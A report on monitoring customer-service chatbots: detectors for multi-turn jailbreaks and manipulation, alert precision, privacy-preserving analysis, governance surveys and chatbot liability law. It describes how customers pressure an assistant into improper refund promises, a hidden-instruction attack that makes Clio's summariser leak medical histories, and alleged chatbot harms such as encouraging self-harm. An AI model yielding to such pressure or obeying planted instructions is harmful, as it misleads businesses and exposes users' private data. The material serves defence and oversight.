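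For a shop, it is simpler to record the refused request. When the assistant refuses a late refund, for example, the software stores "refund, this order, outside 30 days". A model then labels each later message for whether the customer wants the same thing and whether they have supplied a new fact that the order record can confirm. The software counts repeats without a new fact and raises an alert at three. This catches repeated requests even when the customer's wording or mood changes, and the count resets when the customer sends a valid receipt. The shop would have to check the model's labels against human ones before relying on them.

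### What detectors catch and what they cost

Monitoring every exchange with a large model can take nearly as much compute as running the assistant. Anthropic and Google both reduce the compute needed by running a small check before a larger one. The first check is a *probe*, a small program that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text.

In Anthropic's system, a probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, using about one-fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier.

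In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Their findings informed the monitoring of live Gemini products, though they say the problem of monitoring multi-turn conversations is still only partly solved.

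*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with a memory that carries over from one word to the next, so its score reflects earlier messages. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text.

| Detector | Target | Caught | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
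| Corll | Manipulative phrases | 90.8% of attack conversations | 1.2% of harmless conversations | No extra model |
| Hu and colleagues | Multi-turn jailbreaks | 92.1% of attack conversations | 2.8% of harmless conversations | A small separate model |
| Zhang and colleagues (Conf-Guard) | Multi-turn jailbreaks | 53% of human-written attacks, 88–97% of machine-written ones | Set at 5% of harmless conversations | A classifier and a text comparison each turn |
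| Cunningham and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | All but one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of live requests | 1/40 of a single large classifier |
| Alfano and colleagues | Cyber misuse | 93.1% of harmful passages | Set at no more than 5% of harmless validation conversations | 0.6% less output, plus one more graphics processor |

The rates use different units and test sets, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. Conf-Guard missed 3% and 13% of attacks in two machine-written sets but 47% of those written by people, in tests on an assistant that the researchers had deliberately made compliant. Any detector tested only on simulated attacks may do much worse with customers.

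None of these systems checks for refund promises, and only whoever runs the model can attach a probe to it. The retailer can still copy the two-stage design. A simple program picks out replies that mention money, exceptions or agreement, and a model then compares them with the order record. If the assistant sends 50,000 replies a month and the first stage passes on 5%, the model has to check only 2,500.

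### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 of which contain a failure, and a detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No failure | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alerts, about 8%, are real. One person spending three minutes on each alert would need about 14 working weeks to read them all.

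Catching every failure would raise the detector's precision, the share of its alerts that are real, only to 9%. Cutting its false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision to 47%. Precision also depends on how common failures are, so a detector can score much higher in a test than in live traffic. Hu and colleagues report a precision of 95.9%, but 42% of their test conversations were attacks. With one failure per 1,000 conversations, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 3%.

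The clothing retailer is better off because its failures are more common. If 48 of its 10,000 monthly conversations contain an improper promise, the 90%/1% detector raises about 143 alerts, of which 43 are real. One employee could read all 143 in a day.

Safeguards most need watching in long conversations, which also produce the most false alarms because each message adds another chance of one. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message gives a 40-message conversation a 3.9% chance (1 − 0.999^40) of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a rate of about 0.025% per message.

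Missed failures are harder to count. In the large example, about one in 9,900 unflagged conversations contains a failure, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The retailer can learn more about misses by running the detector on audit transcripts in which people have already marked the improper promises. It can count false alarms by running the detector silently on live traffic for a few weeks, as Anthropic did.

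### What to do when an alert comes

Because most alerts may be false, the first response should do little harm to an innocent customer.

The mildest response is to refuse again. If the model writes the refusal, it works from the same conversation history and could make a new mistake. A prewritten message can't contain an accidental promise. It should state what would change the answer, such as a receipt with a later date, because some customers who receive it will be entitled to a refund.

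The software can also restart the context by replacing the full conversation with a neutral summary, the order record and the policy. This removes the partial concessions that Salmani and Lewis suspect encourage further ones, and in Shnaidman's experiments it worked far more often than a warning did. An innocent customer may not notice the restart if the summary keeps every relevant fact they gave.

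Handing over to a person makes sense when the answer depends on something the assistant can't check, such as a manager's approval, or when the customer seems distressed. The staff member should receive the transcript with unverified claims marked. Otherwise the customer is just telling the same story to someone new, and the summary may present "your manager agreed" as a fact. Because staff time is limited, the retailer should set a higher threshold for a handover than for a restart.

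Conf-Guard ends the chat, which is the most drastic response. In the example with a million conversations, this would cut off 9,990 people to stop 900 failures. It could also abandon someone in distress. A determined customer can open a new chat anyway, so the retailer should store the refused request with the order, where the assistant can see it in the next conversation.

If an alert arrives after the customer has read the promise, none of these responses withdraws it. Someone has to contact the customer and decide whether to honour the promise.

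### Where privacy limits monitoring

Customers explain late returns by mentioning illnesses, divorces and deaths, so a complete log contains sensitive personal information. Deleting it early protects customers but destroys evidence. If the retailer erases chats after 30 days, it can't check a complaint that arrives on day 40. It could keep disputed and flagged conversations until it has resolved them, and reduce the rest to a short record of the order, configuration version and outcome. The short record is enough to count promises, but not to check whether the judge labelled them correctly. Legal duties to keep logs may limit how much the retailer can delete.

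Some companies have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their messages after answering. The provider then can't help reconstruct a conversation, so the company's own log may be the only copy, and a company that leaves logging off has no record.

Consent affects who appears in the data. In a 2026 pilot that gave outside researchers access to usage patterns, Anthropic drew its coding conversations only from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. If a retailer applies a similar limit, customers in a bitter dispute may be less willing to agree, and the measured failure rate could be too low.

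### Patterns without transcripts

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, shows analysts patterns across many conversations without showing them the conversations themselves. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model first extracts features of each chat, such as its topic. The system then groups similar chats, and another model writes a title and summary for each group.

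Clio protects privacy in four ways. The first model leaves out private details, Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, the group summaries again leave out private details, and a final model removes any summary that still contains them. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic chats to the right category. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Analysts have used Clio to find problems that no single transcript would reveal, including a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. They also used it to find topics where Anthropic's safety classifiers raised too many or too few alerts. A retailer could similarly learn that complaints about boots lead to far more improper promises than complaints about coats.

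Clio's summaries lose detail. If only a dozen customers have discovered a phrase that wins a refund, the minimum group size may keep them out of the results, and nobody can establish from a summary what the assistant told one customer on 3 March. Clio's published results also leave out business and API customers, so they don't cover assistants like the retailer's. The retailer would have to run its own version.

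Aggregation doesn't guarantee privacy either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio filled with public chats and synthetic medical ones. The attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and submits chats that resemble that person's but contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to reveal the illness. The attacker submits one fewer chat than the minimum group size, so Clio keeps the group only if it also includes the real chat. The attack extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, though fewer were vulnerable when Clio analysed more conversations.

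Anthropic acknowledged the risk, and its outside auditors later failed to identify any user in the pilot's data. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider that outside researchers, or people who know them, might plant chats in a study. They want formal mathematical guarantees, which Tamkin and colleagues consider difficult to apply to free-text summaries. The attack is less of a threat to a retailer that keeps its summaries internal, because an outsider who plants chats can't read the summaries.

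### Turning a confirmed failure into a test

Once staff confirm that the assistant made an improper promise, they should save the conversation and its configuration before changing anything. They can then replay the last step, say, 50 times. If the promise appears in 30 replies, the failure is easy to reproduce. If it appears once, the failure depended partly on chance, and the retailer will need many more runs to tell whether a repair has worked.

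Next they replay the conversation with earlier messages removed one at a time, to find out which ones matter. If the promise disappears when they delete the claim about a manager, the scenario for the test set should keep that claim. It should also replace the customer's personal details and come in several wordings. The test set also needs a version in which the manager really did approve the refund. After the repair, the retailer runs both versions, along with the rest of the audit.

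Confirmed failures can also improve the detector, and Conf-Guard uses them to set its threshold. To stop at least 90% of similar attacks before the forbidden reply appears, it chooses a threshold that would have stopped at least 0.9 × (n + 1) of n known attacks. That means at least 55 of 60 known attacks, or all of them if there are only 15. With 15, it could meet a 95% target only by stopping every chat. The guarantee holds on average, and only if future attacks come from the same mix as the known ones. When Zhang and colleagues tested the system on unfamiliar types of attack, it met its target in most but not all cases.

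The retailer should therefore calibrate the detector on failures found through customer complaints, staff reports and audits, as well as those the detector found itself. Using only the detector's own finds would make it look more sensitive than it is, because those are by definition failures it can catch.

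## Why organisations struggle to govern what their assistants say

Someone at the retailer has to collect complaints, recalibrate the detector and repeat the tests after each repair. In many companies nobody has this job, and the people who could do it lack the information, the time or the authority.

Rao and colleagues asked practitioners what makes monitoring difficult. Their report for NIST, AI 800-4 (March 2026), draws on 87 papers and three online workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and passages from the papers by theme. They identified five obstacles that arise whatever a company is monitoring for: a lack of trusted methods and tools, poor visibility, the pace of change, incentives and culture, and limited resources.

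The report records practitioners' views and does not measure how common each obstacle is. At the largest workshop, which had 157 attendees, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers (attendees could choose more than one role). Companies like the retailer may therefore have had little input. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, before most of today's models came out.

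### No standard measure of a false promise

"It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one participant said. A vendor can sell every shop the same tool for counting insults, but each shop has to define its own measure of improper refund promises, because what counts as improper depends on its policy and order records. Another participant complained that their organisation could not easily build a shared monitoring platform because each use of AI needs its own metrics.

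Without standards, results are also hard to interpret. If the retailer finds 48 improper promises in a month, it has no retail norm to compare that with. Participants wanted companies to set a baseline and decide in advance how far a result may move from it before someone has to act. Suppose the count rises to 60 the next month and 72 the month after. A manager who compares each month only with the previous one can attribute both rises to chance. The overall rise from 48 to 72 is much harder to dismiss, because a difference that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

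### What the provider, the deployer and the filter vendor each know

Suppose the assistant starts promising more late refunds. The provider's staff know that they have just released a warmer version of the model, but they don't know the retailer's refund policy and never hear from its customers. The retailer's staff hear the complaints but may not know that the model has changed. The filter vendor's program receives messages without order dates, so "your refund is on its way" looks normal. None of the three organisations has enough information to find the cause.

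Rao and colleagues cite research that describes the same problem from the provider's side: a developer doesn't know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back. Sharing more information would help, but the transcripts contain customers' personal data, and the retailer's privacy commitments may prevent it from passing them on. The provider may also regard details of its model as trade secrets. Participants also said that companies have little incentive to report incidents.

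Even a retailer that wants to report the problem may not know where to send it. Companies have channels for reporting security flaws in software, but one participant found it unclear whether a model's behaviour belongs in the same channel. Nobody has hacked the retailer's assistant, so a provider's security desk could reasonably reject the report. The retailer has a better chance of having it accepted if it sends evidence that the provider can use without seeing any customer's data: the model version, the date the change began, results from the same tests before and after it, and an invented conversation that reproduces the promise.

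### Tests that go out of date

A provider's update can invalidate last month's test results, and a thorough audit takes time. If the example audit, with its thousands of replies to label, takes three weeks and the provider releases a new model version every six weeks, the retailer has up-to-date results only half the time, unless it can keep using the old version until each audit is finished.

Vendors can also add AI to products that a company already uses. One participant said it was hard to make sure that new vendor features can be monitored and comply with policy before anyone switches them on. For example, the supplier of the retailer's help-desk software might add a button that suggests replies to staff. Customers would then receive refund messages written by a language model, but nobody at the retailer would think to audit them because the retailer hadn't launched an assistant itself.

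Growth in traffic causes a different problem, because people can't review alerts any faster. One employee could read the detector's 143 monthly alerts in a day. If traffic quadruples at Christmas, when the support team is busiest, there will be about 572 alerts, which would take nearly 29 hours to read. The retailer could have a model read the alerts first, but people would then have to check that model's labels.

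### When a broken rule looks like good service

Suppose the retailer judges the assistant's team by customer satisfaction and by the share of chats that end without involving a member of staff. An improper promise improves both figures. A correct refusal may lower the first, and a handover to staff lowers the second. The team can then cause harm without anyone wanting improper promises, just by trying several versions of the system prompt and keeping whichever scores best.

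Participants mentioned *Goodhart's law*, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to improve it, and the *streetlight effect*, the tendency to look where data are easy to find. Satisfaction scores arrive automatically, but someone has to compare a promise with an order to find out that the promise was improper. Adding a target for fewer alerts would not solve this, because the team could meet it by making the detector less sensitive. A failure rate is harder to game if it comes from a random sample of conversations labelled by someone outside the team.

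A company that looks for failures also makes trouble for itself that a competitor can avoid by not looking. If the retailer looks, it will find improper promises, and then it has to contact customers and explain the figures to its directors. Participants mentioned a "move fast and break things" mindset among AI companies, and said vendors won't build monitoring features unless customers are willing to pay for them.

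More procedure can discourage monitoring too. One participant said that an organisation can take months to approve a study of how people use a system, even when the study is exempt from the full rules on human research. If every change to the retailer's detector needs three signatures, its staff may stop improving it.

### Four teams and no owner

Participants also asked who is responsible for putting incidents right, and they asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" At the retailer, each of four teams might say that another team is responsible.

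An assistant can make improper refund promises even when each team does its own job properly. The product team wrote the system prompt and chose the model, but assumes that security checks the replies because security runs the filters. The security team set up those filters to catch attacks and data leaks, so they don't catch a politely worded refund promise. The legal team approved the refund policy but doesn't read transcripts. Customer service hears the complaints first but can't change the prompt. Its staff pay the refunds and record them in the accounts as goodwill gestures, so nobody connects them with the assistant.

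The retailer can fix part of this by giving customer service a separate code for refunds that the assistant promised. It also needs one named owner for the assistant's replies, with the authority to change the prompt, postpone a release and switch the assistant off. If the retailer asks each team separately who could stop the assistant this afternoon and gets different names, the assistant has no effective owner.

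This uncertainty appears fairly common. In a poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and governance specialists, 20% of respondents did not know who would ultimately be accountable if an AI system caused harm, and only 38% named the board or an executive. The poll covered more than 600 IT and business professionals across Europe, according to Sim's *Why is The Gap Between AI Deployment and Responsible Governance Growing?* The software vendor Optro reports that IT is responsible for AI governance in 25% of cases, risk management in 18% and a dedicated team in 10%. Optro has a commercial reason to describe governance as fragmented, so its figures deserve less weight.

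In the same ISACA poll, 40% of respondents said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect. That approval may not cover what an assistant says. If a company counts only paying a refund as an action, for example, its assistant could promise a refund without anyone's approval.

### How many organisations test, monitor or name an owner

The most detailed figures come from Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025*, a survey sponsored by the Australian government. In April and May 2025, the research company questioned 418 AI decision-makers at organisations that had at least 20 employees and were using or introducing AI.

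| Practice | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Have AI standards or guidelines of some kind | 94% |
| Test regularly and rigorously | 34% |
| Have robust processes for ongoing monitoring and testing | 33% |
| Monitor outcomes for customers or employees | 32% |
| Have given designated people responsibility for responsible AI use | 25% |
| Have assessed a vendor's claims about performance | 21% |

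Nearly every organisation had written or adopted some rules, but only about a third had a process for checking whether their systems followed them. Of the 67% that used AI systems from other companies, at most 31% had assessed a vendor's claims.

These answers cover all kinds of AI, and only about half of the organisations used chatbots or virtual assistants. The question about testing also does not separate tests before launch from later ones. The wording of a question also affects the answers. When Fifth Quadrant asked the 259 organisations that used generative AI about their approach to it, 47% said they monitored and evaluated those systems, compared with 33% in the table.

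A participant in Rao and colleagues' study warned that a shortage of experts can lead to "blind spots and overconfidence", and the Australian results suggest that some organisations are overconfident. Although 56% of respondents were highly confident in their organisation's ongoing monitoring and auditing, only 31% said it had set up mechanisms for this.

Fifth Quadrant later put its questions online as a self-assessment, which nearly 250 organisations completed. *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that 45% of them had an AI risk or governance committee, but only 20% had robust processes to detect drift, unintended consequences and emerging risks in live systems. The organisations chose to take part, and Fifth Quadrant sells advice on the subject, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

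Limited resources explain only part of the shortfall. In an article about another governance survey, Dataversity reports that small firms are much less likely to monitor models or define governance roles. In Australia, however, organisations with 20 to 99 employees had implemented an average of 13 of the 45 practices in Fifth Quadrant's index, and those with 1,000 or more averaged only 16, though they could presumably afford more.

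British government surveys are more representative of ordinary businesses but cover monitoring in less detail. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) covered 4,450 businesses and found that 17% of those using AI had no policy on it. Among large businesses, 56% had a formal written policy. DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 24% of businesses using, adopting or considering AI had practices to manage its cyber security risks. The share may well be higher among businesses already using AI. Only 15% of all businesses reviewed the cyber security risks of their immediate suppliers.

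Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* found that 75% of organisations had AI usage policies but fewer than half monitored live systems for accuracy, misuse or drift, according to *AI Governance Doesn't End at Deployment*, a post on the software company Pega's forum. The survey recruited 351 people through newsletters, industry partners and online advertising. People who read newsletters about AI governance probably work for unusually careful organisations, so the survey may overstate how common these practices are.

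Across these surveys, the share that monitors live systems ranges from about a fifth to just under half, depending on who answered and how monitoring was defined. None of the questions covers whether anyone compares an assistant's promises with the company's policy, and the share that does is probably lower.

### Replies from staff members' personal accounts

A company can govern its own assistant well and still send customers text from one it has never tested. Suppose one of the retailer's support staff receives an angry message about a late return. They paste it into a personal ChatGPT account, ask for a sympathetic reply and send the result with few changes. The reply offers a full refund because the chatbot didn't have the retailer's refund policy. The customer takes this as a promise from the retailer. The retailer's records show that an employee sent the reply, but they don't include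 the prompt, the model version or any sign that AI was involved.

Participants in Rao and colleagues' research listed "not knowing who's using what systems where", including on personal devices, among the obstacles to monitoring. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that free public AI tools are more common at work than employer-provided ones (70% versus 42%). ASIS International cites a survey in which 43% of respondents said they shared sensitive workplace information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge.

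Security companies have more direct measurements, though they also sell products to address the problem. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that 47% of AI conversations in the workplaces it covered took place under personal identities. Of the conversations under a work identity, 14% used a personal licence, so about 55% of all conversations took place outside company-managed licences. The data come from LayerX, a security company that Akamai recently bought, and the organisations that use its platform may not be typical. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes a higher figure from the telecoms company Verizon, which found that 67% of users accessed AI services through non-corporate accounts on company devices. The two figures are not directly comparable because Verizon counted users rather than conversations.

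Neither figure measures how much of this text reaches customers. An employee who summarises a meeting on a personal account creates a privacy risk but doesn't make a false promise to a customer. The retailer could find out more by asking its support staff how they write difficult replies, without threatening to punish them.

If the retailer bans personal chatbot accounts, staff might use them on private phones instead of work computers, where the retailer is even less likely to notice. Giving staff an approved drafting tool that includes the refund policy would remove one reason to use a personal account. The retailer can also run its refund check on every message leaving the help-desk system, to compare any promise with the order, whether the assistant, an employee or an employee's chatbot wrote it.

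### The case for limiting what an assistant can promise

Given these obstacles, a company might do better to limit the harm bad replies can do than to try to catch them all. The small British business whose chatbot reportedly offered an 80% discount had some protection of this kind, because its ordering system rejected the code. The owner still had to cancel an order, but did not have to predict what a persistent customer might type.

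The argument is strongest when the possible losses are small. Monitoring pays for itself if

N × r × d × L > C

where N is the number of conversations a month, r is the share that contain an improper promise, d is the share of those that monitoring stops in time, L is the average loss from each, and C is the monthly cost of monitoring.

Suppose an improper promise costs the retailer £60 and monitoring costs £500 a month. With 10,000 conversations a month, a failure rate of 0.48% and a detector that stops 90% of failures, monitoring saves about £2,590 a month and is worth buying. A shop with the same failure rate but only 500 conversations a month would save about £130, so it would do better to honour the occasional bad promise than to pay for monitoring.

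Limits on the assistant can make monitoring poor value for the larger retailer too. Suppose its software checks the order and sends every refund decision as a prewritten message, while the model writes only the rest of the conversation. The model still occasionally hints at a refund, but improper promises fall from 48 a month to 5. Monitoring would now save 5 × 0.9 × £60 = £270 a month, about half what it costs. Without monitoring, staff would also not have to read customers' accounts of illness and divorce.

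Some participants in Rao and colleagues' study asked questions that point towards this approach, though Rao and colleagues do not argue for it themselves. These participants complained about the cost and privacy risks of comprehensive monitoring, and asked whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk. They also asked at what point an AI feature in a commercial product changes so little that it needs no monitoring of its own.

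### Where limits are not enough

The calculation includes only the retailer's losses. Suppose its policy allows late refunds for faulty goods, but the order record has no field for faults. The software will send a prewritten refusal to a customer whose coat has fallen apart. If the customer gives up, the accounts show no loss. Tighter limits on what the assistant can promise can make these wrongful refusals more common. Participants in the NIST workshops observed that deployers lack incentives to worry about harm to other people.

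Checking whether an assistant wrongly refuses requests need not take long. If 5% of refusals are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including at least one wrongful refusal, and a person could read the sample in a day.

Limits on an assistant's actions also don't prevent harm caused by what it says. A chatbot can give a victim of abuse unsafe advice about spyware without issuing a refund or changing a database, and nobody can take the advice back. The retailer can instruct its assistant to pass distressed customers to a person, but the assistant or a detector first has to recognise that they are distressed. What the assistant says can also cost the retailer money, because it may have a legal duty to honour a promise that its assistant had no authority to make.

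Limiting the size of each loss does not limit the total. If customers share a phrase that gets the assistant to offer a £5 voucher, the retailer could give away thousands of vouchers in a weekend. It can limit the total by counting vouchers and refund exceptions each day and pausing them when the number is unusually high. This is still a form of monitoring, but it uses only counts from the order system, so nobody has to read conversations.

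The limits can also stop working. Suppose the retailer starts selling in Poland before anyone has translated the prewritten messages, and a developer lets the model write refund decisions in Polish until the translations are ready. The assistant can now make any promise in Polish, although the policy and design documents still describe a system restricted to prewritten messages. Someone has to test the limits after every change, so this approach needs an owner as much as monitoring does.

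The participants' question about risk can have different answers within a single assistant. For questions about parcels, the retailer may need only logs and an occasional sample. Refunds justify the order check, the daily count and a monthly reading of refusals. When a customer shows signs of distress, a bad reply could do harm that a payment can't repair, so live monitoring is worth paying for even if it never saves the retailer money.

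## What law and contracts require of the deployer

A customer who has a written promise that the assistant should not have made may try to hold the retailer to it. Only a few rulings deal with what chatbots tell people, and the best known is about a refund.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that claims could not be made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduction within a week, but did not receive it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading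 words".

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on the site. The site also had a page with the correct information, but this did not help the airline, because customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

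The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused him a loss. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision carries less legal authority than its fame suggests. It came from a tribunal rather than a court, as Business Law Today notes. The tribunal decided the claim on written submissions, and an employee represented the airline. Air Canada argued that its contract terms protected it but never filed the relevant part, so the tribunal did not have to decide whether well-drafted terms would have protected the airline.

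Moffatt's screenshot was the evidence of what the chatbot had written. Air Canada offered no evidence of the reduced fare, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. If a retailer keeps no log, the customer's screenshot could likewise be the only record of a disputed chat.

### Rulings since then

In May 2025, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. It first replied that it could not open the document the journalist had asked about, then gave the false answer when the journalist tried again. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors and on the fact that the journalist had not believed the answer.

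On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did so. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

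Heaton, a technology adviser, concludes that a business is responsible for whatever its chatbot tells customers. That goes further than the ruling, which concerned false claims about other companies, not a promise to a customer. The Georgia and Munich cases also differ in law and facts, so they don't establish when a warning is enough.

In July 2026, a court rejected Google's attempt to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false AI-generated statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The decision lets the case continue but does not establish that Google is liable.

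Other suits concern harm to people who confided in a chatbot. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a claim that ChatGPT, lacking safeguards, drove a user deeper into delusions and encouraged a suicide attempt. In a Florida case over a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). These are allegations and defences, but if such cases reach judgment, they may show how courts treat safeguards that weaken over a long conversation.

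### Is a promise binding if the customer got it by insisting?

No court appears to have decided whether a company is bound by an answer that a user extracted through sustained pressure. Moffatt asked an ordinary question and got a wrong answer, but the customer with the 45-day-old coat may have read the policy and been refused several times first.

Those refusals would help the retailer by making it harder for the customer to argue that it was reasonable to rely on the final answer. The customer could reply that shops often make exceptions for people who complain, so "I've approved this as an exception" sounds like a decision. That argument is fairly convincing if the customer was honest, but much weaker if the customer invented a manager's approval, because the retailer could then blame its mistake on the false statement.

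Timing may matter as much as pressure. Moffatt bought the flights because of the chatbot's answer, but the customer with the coat had paid for it before any promise. If the retailer refuses the refund, that customer may have lost nothing by relying on the chat, except perhaps the cost of posting the coat back. Contract law may not help either, because in England and many other common-law countries a promise normally binds only if the other side gives something in return.

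A promise made before the sale is riskier for the retailer. If a shopper asks whether a coat can be returned after two months, is told yes and then buys it, the case looks much more like *Moffatt*. The retailer's audit should therefore include people who have not bought anything yet. Otherwise, the assistant could pass the audit on late refunds while misstating the rules to new customers.

The customer who talked a British shop's chatbot into an 80% discount would probably find it harder to enforce the offer. A buyer who knows that an offer is a mistake generally can't hold the seller to it, and this customer's hour of bargaining with the chatbot suggests that they knew. A court would need the whole transcript to judge what the customer knew, because a screenshot of the last message would show only the offer.

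### Is a support assistant "high-risk" in the EU?

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on testing, logging and monitoring, but most apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act also applies to a British retailer if customers in the EU use its assistant's replies.

The Act also uses "provider" differently from the AI industry. The definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, includes anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The retailer may therefore be the legal provider of its assistant as well as the deployer, even though OpenAI or Anthropic provides the model inside it. If the assistant were high-risk, the retailer could have both sets of duties.

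An ordinary support assistant is almost certainly not high-risk. Apart from AI in regulated products, the classification depends on a list of uses in eight areas, such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and the list does not include answering questions about parcels and refunds. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive and base the classification on the system's intended purpose.

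New features could change that. If the retailer lets shoppers pay in instalments and the assistant assesses whether they are creditworthy, that use is on the list. Splitting the work between two programs would not avoid the rules, because the draft guidelines treat parts that jointly influence a decision as one system. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's purpose, but it can help show that the AI does only a narrow or preparatory task, for which there is an exemption.

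A telephone version could also qualify if it detected distress from a caller's voice, because emotion recognition is on the list. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, which can include data about how someone speaks. A detector that analyses only typed messages would normally fall outside that definition.

The Act determines a system's purpose from its sales material as well as its instructions. DLA Piper (2026) warns that under the draft guidelines, a provider that markets a general-purpose product for recruitment may not be able to keep it off the high-risk list by excluding such uses in its terms of service. The retailer should keep this in mind when a vendor advertises uses that its contract excludes.

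### What the EU rules require, and from when

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most high-risk duties. One reason it gives is that the technical standards companies need for compliance are late. The dates below apply to the listed uses, while the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

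| Part of the AI Act | What it requires | Applies from | Requires multi-turn tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Article 5, new prohibitions | Safeguards against intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Not explicitly |
| Article 12 | Automatic logging in high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | No |
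| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and resistance to attack in high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Article 26 | Monitoring and log-keeping by deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Article 72 | Monitoring by providers of high-risk systems after sale | In practice, 2 December 2027 | No |

Article 72 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

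The retailer already has to meet the disclosure rule. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that the delay in the AI Act did not include this rule.

The EU AI Act's robustness rule comes closest to addressing sustained pressure. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from interaction with people. They must also resist "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. It isn't clear whether a customer counts as unauthorised when the company has invited them to use the chat. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in this article and in Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Article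 55 requires adversarial testing, but that duty falls on the companies that supply the models, and the article does not specify how many conversational turns a test must include.

Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. A company that tested a conversational high-risk system with single prompts could find that choice hard to defend, because results can change a lot over several turns. This is an interpretation of the rule, and regulators have yet to apply it.

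Article 12 requires providers to build automatic logging into high-risk systems, according to the unofficial guide agentliability-eu.pages.dev. The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires deployers in general to keep logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so a high-risk deployer could not normally erase its logs after 30 days. The unofficial guide also lists a one-year minimum for public authorities, which does not match the official text.

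Under the same article, deployers must monitor the system according to its instructions. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, as the Act defines the term, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of fundamental-rights law, so a single improper refund promise would not normally qualify.

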